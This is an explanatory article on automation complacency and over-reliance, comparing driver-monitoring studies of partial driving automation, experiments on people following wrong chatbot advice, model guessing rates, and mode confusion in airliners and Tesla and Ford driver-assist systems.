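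According to the review, experts are as prone as novices to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If that also holds for chatbots, a line under the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes will do little. But the review predates modern chatbots, and experiments now directly measure how often people follow a chatbot's wrong advice.

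### Four weeks with a Volvo

People in the simulator used the automation for two hours, whereas IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab followed drivers for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes the first results. Participants included ten Massachusetts volunteers who borrowed a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that drivers are supposed to use with their hands on the wheel. At first, these drivers were about as attentive with the system on as off. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, according to corrected figures that IIHS published later. Those signs included handling a phone, using the car's controls and letting go of the wheel.

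In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with three groups, the first of which was the original ten. Analysts marked on the video when drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, reaching for something or reading. The researchers counted only driving above 25 mph on highways and similar limited-access roads, which left about 139 hours from 29 people.

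| Share of driving time spent on these activities | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

For the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving for themselves, but after that they were more distracted. From the first half of the study to the second, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose 3.3-fold in group A (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 11.2) and 4.4-fold in group B (1.2 to 15.8). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Group A's interval just includes 1, which would mean no change.

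In the first two weeks, the odds of distraction for Group C's drivers were already 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist on as with it off, and they did not become more distracted with it over the month.

The groups also differed in what they did while distracted or hands-free. Drivers in group A took both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first half and 6.2% in the second, a more than ninefold rise in the odds. IIHS's correction gives a 17-fold increase over the month, but in the later analysis the 17-fold difference is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second half. Group B drivers almost never let go of the wheel, but they ate, groomed themselves and reached for things. In group C, most of the distraction involved phones or the car's controls.

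These results rest on very little driving. In the second half of the study, group A used Pilot Assist for one hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours, so group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes across ten people. Many of these drivers had largely stopped using the system by then, so the averages depend heavily on the few who still liked it.

Group C provides far more data, with 18 hours of Pilot Assist use in the first half and nearly 8 in the second, but it differed from the other groups in several ways. Its drivers covered more than twice as much highway as either of the other groups. Volvo dealers had updated the software twice by then, and the first update had made the steering cut out less often. The researchers also told group C about the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard mostly about its limits. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated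 with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that driving a lot on roads where the system performs well may have made group C relax sooner. That seems plausible, but the study cannot separate the effect of this driving from the effects of the training or the software.

### Six to eight weeks of commuting in Utah

A larger project at the University of Utah, reported in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers lent one of five car models, including two Teslas and a Volvo, to each of 30 people who had never used a Level 2 system. The drivers took a road test, commuted in the car for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the test.

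During the tests, a device taped to the driver's forearm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button as quickly as possible. People respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention, so a longer response time indicates greater mental effort. Each person drove with and without automation on a straight, busy interstate and on a winding one through the mountains, with a researcher in the car.

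| Average response time (milliseconds) | First test | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight interstate, manual | 431 | 419 |
| Straight interstate, automation on | 476 | 439 |
| Mountain interstate, manual | 435 | 434 |
| Mountain interstate, automation on | 483 | 479 |

At first, automation slowed drivers' responses by about 45 milliseconds on both the straight road and the mountain road. After weeks of practice, the delay had shrunk to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but had hardly changed on the mountain road. So drivers were putting less effort into supervising the car on the straight road than they had at first, but still slightly more than they put into driving it themselves.

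Strayer and colleagues interpret the slower responses as closer attention to driving. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*, the journal version of these tests, describe the same result as a heavier cognitive load. A heavier load doesn't necessarily mean closer attention, since a driver who is wondering why the car has just braked is working hard but may not be watching the road any better. Scalp electrodes recorded brain activity linked to mental workload and visual engagement, and these recordings showed no effect of automation.

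Drivers probably also behave better with a researcher in the car. For the weeks of commuting, the Utah team relied on cameras instead. They also told drivers not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week, which the Volvo studies did not do.

That control day matters because drivers choose when to switch automation on. The Utah drivers used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when a sensible person would also put the phone away. They texted more with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the control days. Only listening to the radio was clearly more common with automation on than on the control days. Drivers did more unrelated things as the weeks passed, both with and without automation.

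Some of the gap between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the Volvo studies may have the same explanation, since those drivers also chose when to use the system. The increase in distraction over time is harder to explain this way, but that finding is based on only about an hour of driving.

However, the Utah cars issued more warnings per minute as the weeks went by, mostly because drivers were not putting enough force on the wheel. Strayer and colleagues think this shows that drivers were supervising in a more relaxed way. The drivers may also have learned that the warnings mattered little, as drivers have since done with Tesla's reminders.

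The road studies suggest that people can supervise a Level 2 car and that many do so when the road is difficult or someone is watching. On easy roads, as they gain experience, at least some of them shift some of their attention to other things. How much of this is due to the automation itself is still uncertain.

### When skipping a check makes sense

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray thought researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how safety investigations use the term, quotes him and Toshiyuki Inagaki objecting that the word is a way "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

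Moray argues that a person monitoring several things should decide how often to check each one by how often it fails and how serious its failures are, so a very reliable system needs few checks. Because looking at one thing means not looking at another, even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable system fails. Missing a failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

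The flight-simulator experiments instead measured missed faults. The researchers also told participants to concentrate on the two manual jobs, while warning them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model intended to supply the missing standard. The model calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and assigns a penalty to departures from it. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This suggests that complacency is real and that Moray's objection does not explain it away. But the result depends on how the model weights a missed fault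 against an unnecessary glance, and users outside a simulation aren't given those weights.

For a single piece of advice, the calculation is simple. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *c* the cost of checking in time and trouble. A check pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check catches four errors in five (*q* = 0.8), a mistake costs $500, and checking takes $10 worth of effort. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20, which is more than the effort it takes. The break-even point is an error rate of 2.5%, or one wrong answer in 40. If only 1% are wrong, a check is worth $4, so it is rational never to check answers of this kind, even though one in a hundred will cost $500.

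The cost of a check, the possible loss and the chance that the check catches a mistake (*q*) matter as much as the error rate. At the same 1% error rate, a $3 check would be worth making, and so would a $10 check on advice that could lose the user $5,000. For a user who knows too little to judge the answer, *q* might be only 0.2. A $10 check would then not be worth making even at a 5% error rate, because it would usually miss the mistake.

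The rule works only if people's estimate of *p* is about right. Users who seldom hear about a chatbot's mistakes will put *p* too low, so they will over-trust the system and skip checks that were worth making, even if they apply the rule correctly. An average can also mislead, because a chatbot that is right 99% of the time overall may be wrong far more often on obscure questions.

It is harder to defend drivers in this way. Suppose, for illustration, that a Level 2 car needs rescuing once in 10,000 highway miles, that an uncaught failure costs $100,000, and that an attentive driver catches 80% of failures. In five seconds at 70 mph, the car covers about a tenth of a mile, so the chance that it will need rescuing in that time is about 1 in 100,000. Watching the road for those five seconds is then worth about 80 cents, or more than $500 an hour. Few people would pay that much to avoid boredom.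 But a driver who looks away for five seconds will get away with it about 99,999 times in 100,000, and so will learn almost nothing about the risk from experience. A driver who considers only their own safety also ignores the part of the loss that falls on other people, such as a child getting off a school bus.

### When a better system lets more errors through

If people check a reliable system less, improving the system could in principle leave them worse off. For example, a user might get 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The user has learned to be wary, so they catch 95 of the 100 errors and act on 5. A new version is right 99% of the time, but the user has relaxed and catches only 3 of the 10 errors, so they now act on 7 instead of 5.

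The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how far the user's checking falls.

| Share of the new version's 10 errors that the user catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 95% (no fall in checking) | 0.5 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 60% | 4 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 7 |
| 0% (no checking) | 10 |

If the new version makes 10 errors where the old one made 100, a user who used to miss 5% of errors can now miss half of them and let no more through than before. Anyone who catches more than half is better off and saves effort too. Even a user who catches just 30% might reasonably prefer the new version, provided that none of the missed errors is a disaster, because they get 90 more correct answers and save many hours of checking while missing two more errors than before.

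The 1992 experiment offers a rough test. In one constant-reliability condition, the software left participants two faults per block to catch, and in the other it left seven. Participants caught a similar share in both conditions. Those with the better software were no less complacent, but they missed fewer faults overall because there were fewer to catch.

The example also assumes a user who checks unusually well. A user who catches only 60% of the errors at 90% reliability acts on 40 wrong answers in every 1,000, but would act on only 10 with the new version, even without checking it. A better system does the most harm to people who checked the old one very well, as trained operators in a control room might. If ordinary chatbot users catch few errors, they lose little by checking less, and better answers should nearly always help them.

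However, people who find a chatbot more reliable will probably ask it more questions, including ones they would once have taken to a doctor or a lawyer. If a user accepts 4,000 answers unchecked instead of 1,000, they are back to 40 mistakes, and some of these may concern more serious matters than before.

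## How often people follow wrong advice from a chatbot

How much chatbot users lose by checking less depends on how many errors they caught before. Researchers can't reliably measure this from chat histories, because they seldom know which answers were wrong or what the user would have done without them. Experimenters avoid both problems by planting errors and having some participants work without AI.

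### Counting two kinds of mistake

In the simplest study design, one group answers a set of questions alone, and another answers the same questions with an AI whose errors the researchers control. The researchers count how many of the AI's wrong answers the second group followed and how many of its right answers the group rejected. In the following invented example, one user makes 100 decisions with a chatbot that is right 80 times.

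| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The user followed 15 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 75%, and rejected 8 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. The user followed wrong advice in only 15% of all 100 decisions, but that figure would fall if the chatbot improved, even if the user got no better at spotting errors.

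The user makes 72 right decisions by following good advice. If they also find the right answer in three of the five cases where they reject bad advice, they make 75 right decisions in total. They would have made 80 by accepting everything. This user follows three-quarters of the wrong answers and still rejects too much, because eight of the 13 answers they reject are right.

The group without AI is needed because a person can agree with a wrong answer without being misled by it. Someone who already thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will accept a chatbot's statement that it is. This counts as over-reliance even though the chatbot didn't change the person's mind. Only a comparison with people working alone can show how many decisions the chatbot changed.

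### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first study, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot on screen. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, chosen at random. It presented the wrong answers confidently.

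Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this tendency to adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

In Shaw and Nave's study, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles where they never opened the chat. When the chatbot was wrong, they left the chat closed 47% of the time. If they did as well on those puzzles as people working alone, that gives about 22 right answers per 100 puzzles. In the other 53%, they rejected the wrong answer a fifth of the time, which adds at most 11. The total is close to the observed 31.5, and about two-thirds of it comes from puzzles where they hadn't opened the chat.

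The 80% overstates the harm, though, because people working alone also got 54% of the puzzles wrong, probably in most cases with the same tempting answer that the chatbot gave. This suggests that of every 80 wrong answers chat users accepted, they would have given about 54 anyway, and the chatbot caused about 26. The comparison is rough because the people who opened the chat may have been worse at puzzles than those who didn't.

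A second and a third study repeated the test. In the second, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third included a group that received bonuses and feedback, which the table excludes.

| Participants with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time | Number | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, in the laboratory | 238 | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 257 | 74.6% | 19.7% |
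| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 228 | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 212 | 80.0% | 12.4% |

Participants with no time limit caught slightly fewer errors than those under time pressure, so haste does not seem to explain over-reliance. They followed three-quarters of the wrong answers even though, unlike a driver with two seconds to brake, they had as long as they wanted. Time pressure seems to have made people reject more good advice, although some of them may have run out of time.

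Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, so the results measure how well people spot errors by thinking alone. Someone with a search engine and a reason to care might do better. In the first study, people were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they said they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did well on a two-minute reasoning test.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

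Unlike puzzle-solvers, who can at least check an answer with arithmetic, many people who ask a chatbot for advice have no way to test the answer. Their best response may be to admit that they still don't know.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people respond to wrong AI advice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

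In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. A repeat with a new group found rates of 44% and 3%. In a later experiment that also recorded accuracy and confidence, people without AI were right 28% of the time and had an average confidence of about 30, while those with AI were right 10% of the time and had an average confidence of about 76. Participants with AI asked it for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions.

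Financial stakes made participants somewhat more careful. When they earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% of answers right instead of 10%. People who faced the same stakes without AI got 33% right.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, as when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. With no money at stake, the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. People may therefore become less likely to leave questions unanswered even if they never choose to consult a chatbot.

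This is close to a worst case, because the advice was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question. The experiments show little about how people treat a chatbot that is usually right. But replacing "I don't know" with a chatbot's answer matters for advice in particular, since people often go to a doctor or a lawyer because they don't know something. A tenant who doesn't know the deadline for an appeal will probably ring someone, but may not if a chatbot has given them a date.

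### Whether expertise protects doctors

The experiments with film trivia and puzzles tested people with no special knowledge. Doctors know far more about the questions they ask a chatbot, and the doctors in one recent trial had also studied how AI makes mistakes.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes this trial, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive error-free suggestions and the others to receive suggestions with serious clinical errors deliberately inserted. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, specified three cases with flawed advice and three with sound advice, in random order, so that doctors could not learn to distrust all of it.

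About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their course in AI literacy did not prevent this. It may still have helped, but its effect is unknown because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The score combines several parts of a diagnosis, so it does not give a rate of over-reliance to compare with the 80% in the puzzle study.

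A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to such a rate. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
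|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with good suggestions. With bad ones, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. This fits poorly with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are as prone to automation bias as novices. Perhaps experience helps when the evidence is in the image and the expert can read it independently. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

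The mammogram suggestions were single scores on a standard scale, with no fluent explanation. Doctors still followed many of them, so persuasive wording can't be the only reason people follow bad advice.

### Why a wrong answer is harder to spot than a stopped truck

A driver who looks up can see a stopped truck, but a chatbot user usually has only the answer itself to go on.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from the text of an answer whether it is right. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

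The researchers then measured how often participants were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 59% to 60%, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

The models' text left out much of the information that could have warned readers about wrong answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can read but users don't normally see. Right answers had higher probabilities than wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time.

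Across the experiments, longer explanations made the problem slightly worse, because they raised people's confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One model's long explanations had about 115 words and its short ones 34. The models tested were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. Today's models make fewer errors on such questions, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot if the obvious ones disappear first.

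Fluent language could plausibly lead people to follow wrong advice, but this is less certain than people often suppose. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not directly tested whether fluent, assured language increases automation bias. The experiment on length comes close. It found that extra words raise confidence, but it measured what people believed about the answer, not whether they acted on it.

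A more obvious obstacle to spotting wrong advice is that most people ask because they don't know the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

In an Oxford study of medical advice, two people sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and needs emergency treatment. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Each person saw only their own answer, so neither could notice the error by comparing the two.

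### How often leading models guess

A chatbot could make its failures visible by declining to answer when it has no good answer. Models differ greatly in how often they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions in areas including health, law and business, and calculates a "hallucination rate". Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include refusals and partial answers. The rate ranges from zero for a model that never guesses when it doesn't know to 100% for one that always does.

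Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest guessing rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's models guess much more, though their rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

A user deciding whether to check an answer needs to know the chance that it is wrong, which depends on how much the model knows as well as on these rates. The firm's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, allows a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, since succeeded by version 5.2, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. By a similar calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

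Fable 5.1 therefore gave more right answers, but roughly one in four of its definite answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Carbon. Users who can check answers would probably prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets more right, but those who can't may be better off with Carbon, which refuses more often, even though it will seem less helpful.

Everyday questions are easier than these, and the firm has removed questions that most models could already answer, so the error rate on something like cooking times should be lower than one in four. A chatbot that searches the web before replying should also guess less often. Asking it how sure it is helps only a little. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, where users most need a warning.

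### When rejecting the advice is the costlier mistake

Planting errors in an AI's advice makes over-reliance easy to measure, but it can also make over-reliance look like the only problem. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong at least half the time. Ordinary chatbots are right far more often on most questions, which gives users more chances to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

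In Shaw and Nave's first study, people followed 79.8% of wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of right ones. If they did the same with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would reject right answers more often than they followed wrong ones. In 1,000 answers, they would reject about 69 of the 950 right ones and follow about 40 of the 50 wrong ones.

At these rates, the two mistakes are equally common when the chatbot is right about 92% of the time. For participants in the second study who had no time limit, the figure is 79%. People might reject less advice from a better chatbot, however, and the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Wrongly distrusting a chatbot might only mean losing an afternoon to a doctor's visit, but it could be fatal if the chatbot had correctly advised calling an ambulance.

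Rejecting a chatbot's advice helps only if people replace a wrong answer with a right one, and usually they don't. In the exam part of Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants agreed with the model on 82% of questions. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have scored slightly higher by always accepting its answer.

Doctors, too, can fail to benefit fully from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases. Half of the physicians could use a language model as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage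 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have disregarded the model's suggestions, and others may have prompted it less well than the researchers did.

A more recent paper, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also cites studies in which language models often diagnosed as well as physicians and sometimes better. If a chatbot is better than its user at a task, the user needs a more specific reason than general suspicion to overrule it.

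The Oxford study shows how much good advice members of the public can miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

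When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, compared with between 66% and 73%, depending on the model, in conversations with participants. One reason was that participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Fewer than 34.5% of participants using a model named a relevant condition in their final answer, so about half of those whose conversation had mentioned one left it out.

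Severe under-reliance is an imperfect description of this result. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant. People were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions, so telling them to trust the chatbot more would have done little good unless they also knew which suggestion to trust.

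Participants without a chatbot were better at naming conditions than those with one, and about equally good at choosing what to do. On their own, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so always following their advice would have improved participants' decisions but would not have been safe. The data are from autumn 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Bean and colleagues doubt that better models will automatically lead to better decisions, because users still choose what to tell the chatbot and which of its suggestions to believe.

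### Whether people check less after months of use

These experiments mostly cover a few questions or cases per person, so they can't show whether people check a chatbot less after months of good answers. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on AI's psychological effects, calls the extent of the cognitive changes from long-term use insufficiently understood. Some of the Volvo drivers relaxed with experience over four weeks, but on this evidence, the idea that chatbot users do the same is still mostly an analogy.

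The radiologists followed many wrong suggestions after only ten right ones, which suggests that trust can form quickly, although the study had no comparison group that skipped those ten. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants' overall confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers. They had no feedback, so most of them probably never noticed the errors. When the researchers later added feedback and bonuses, people still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

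Participants in these studies caught only about a fifth of a chatbot's errors. If people start out checking this poorly, months of use can't make their checking much worse. But most participants had presumably used chatbots before, so their checking may already have declined before the studies began.

Long use could also weaken people's ability to check a chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave cite a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, in which repeated reliance on AI seems to have worsened their performance without it. A person whose skill fades may check every answer as carefully as before and still catch fewer errors.

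To measure how often people follow wrong advice from a chatbot, researchers would have to track the same people for months and record how often they open a cited source, ask a second adviser or reject a wrong answer. Planting errors in advice people really use would give the clearest measurement, but few ethics committees would allow it for questions about medicine or money.

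## Mode confusion in cars and in chatbots

**Mode confusion** is a mistaken belief about which state a system is in or which tasks it is performing. It can lead people to make errors even when they check the system carefully. A driver has mode confusion if they think the car is still steering after it has stopped. Someone who thinks a chatbot looked up a date that it made up may have it too.

### How pilots lost track of the automation

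Psychologists first described mode errors in people using simple devices such as word processors, where a key can do different things in different modes. People usually noticed these mistakes quickly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that highly automated airliners had made the problem harder. The flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It could also change modes by itself, for instance when the plane reached a set altitude.

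Their main example is an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without expecting the mode to change. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, the selection switched it to a mode called "open descent". In this mode, the engines idle, the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and it ignores any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. The plane descended too fast and hit the ground short of the runway. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

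Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that tested their understanding of the automation. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 13 of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he was just following the standard procedure. Some pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Others typed in a new target without switching on a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond as a human copilot would have, by understanding what they wanted.

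The two researchers blamed both displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to follow and gaps in pilots' understanding of its modes. Sarter's review of twenty years of research, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, again names poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* divides the problem by whether the user is wrong about the current mode, how that mode behaves, or when it will change.

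### The nudge that switched off Autosteer

Tesla's Autopilot has far fewer modes than an airliner, but many crashes have involved one of its mode changes. Turning the wheel hard enough cancels Autosteer but leaves the cruise control on. The car keeps its speed, so the driver may feel little difference even though the car has stopped steering.

Drivers seem to have overridden Autosteer by accident in the 111 steering-override crashes that NHTSA counted. Investigators analysed 55 of these in detail. In some, the driver pushed the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, the driver steered intermittently, enough to change the car's heading, and the car usually ran off the road. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

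A rough calculation shows why drivers had so little time. A car six feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has three feet to spare on each side. If it points one degree off the direction of the lane at 70 mph, it moves sideways at nearly two feet a second and crosses the line in less than two seconds.

According to NHTSA, Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer, and their attempts switched Autosteer off. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other makers' systems it tested suspended lane centering while the driver steered, then resumed it without the driver having to do anything else. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares systems in more detail. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep helping while the driver moves the car within its lane. GM's stops helping and resumes only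 after the driver has re-centered the car and let the system take over, sometimes after a delay. Tesla's stays off until the driver switches it back on.

Under Tesla's approach, any steering by the driver ends the car's steering, so drivers should always know who is in charge, provided they know the rule. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, found that most do not. They surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan vehicles who used partial automation at least sometimes. The owners watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other and said how their own system would respond. Most people in every group, including Tesla and GM owners, thought the steering support would stay on, and only a small minority in each group thought it would switch off completely.

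These owners had experience with their cars. The Tesla owners had had theirs for an average of 21 months. To enter the survey, everyone had to find the part of the dashboard display that shows whether the system is helping to steer. About half of those who reached this task failed it and dropped out, although some of them may not have owned the system they claimed to have. The people who passed knew where to look for the mode, but many were wrong about what would change it.

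This belief would explain the override crashes well. A driver who expects the car to keep steering after a nudge has no reason to take over. But investigators cannot confirm it from the cars' logs, and some drivers may have bumped the wheel while looking at something else. An attentive driver would see the car drifting even without knowing which mode it was in. NHTSA blames the combination of the drivers' disengagement and Autopilot's design. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists mode confusion first among the problems that Tesla's recall addressed. The recall's remedy for it was an optional setting that cancels the cruise control along with Autosteer.

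### Ford's two modes

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed in both of its modes, but the driver has different duties in each. The NTSB describes the version involved in the two fatal crashes of 2024.

| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Any road with suitable lanes and markings | Certain mapped highways, which Ford calls Blue Zones |
| How the car checks on the driver | Force on the wheel, and gaze | Gaze |
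| Top cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |
| First alert if the driver lets go of the wheel | After 15 seconds | None |

The instrument panel shows a different icon for each mode. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) explains that in hands-free mode the display also turns blue and shows a text message. When the car leaves a Blue Zone, the system notifies the driver and hands back control. If it can no longer detect the lane lines, it displays "RESUME CONTROL" and sounds a tone.

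Ford also tells drivers that if the hands-free icon is missing, the car is in hands-on mode, "which is simply Adaptive Cruise Control". This is misleading because adaptive cruise control alone does not steer, while the hands-required mode that the NTSB describes also keeps the car centred in its lane. A driver who relies on Ford's explanation could be wrong about whether the car is steering.

Drivers can also change the mode without meaning to. If they press the accelerator and exceed 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode. As at Bangalore, an action taken for another purpose changes the mode, but the consequences should be milder because the car keeps steering and only requires hands on the wheel. Above 65 mph, the cruise control no longer slows for stationary vehicles, which is in effect another change of mode, though Ford doesn't present it as one.

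Ford knew before the launch that people might be confused, according to internal documents from 2018 and 2019 reviewed by The Wall Street Journal. In the first study, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with GM's Super Cruise. Four in five missed the first flashing green light, the signal to take back control, though they noticed later warnings. In 2019, drivers tried Ford's own system, then in development, on a California highway. Sixty per cent wrongly believed that the system would bring the car back if it veered out of its lane, and more than half failed to press the correct cruise-control button.

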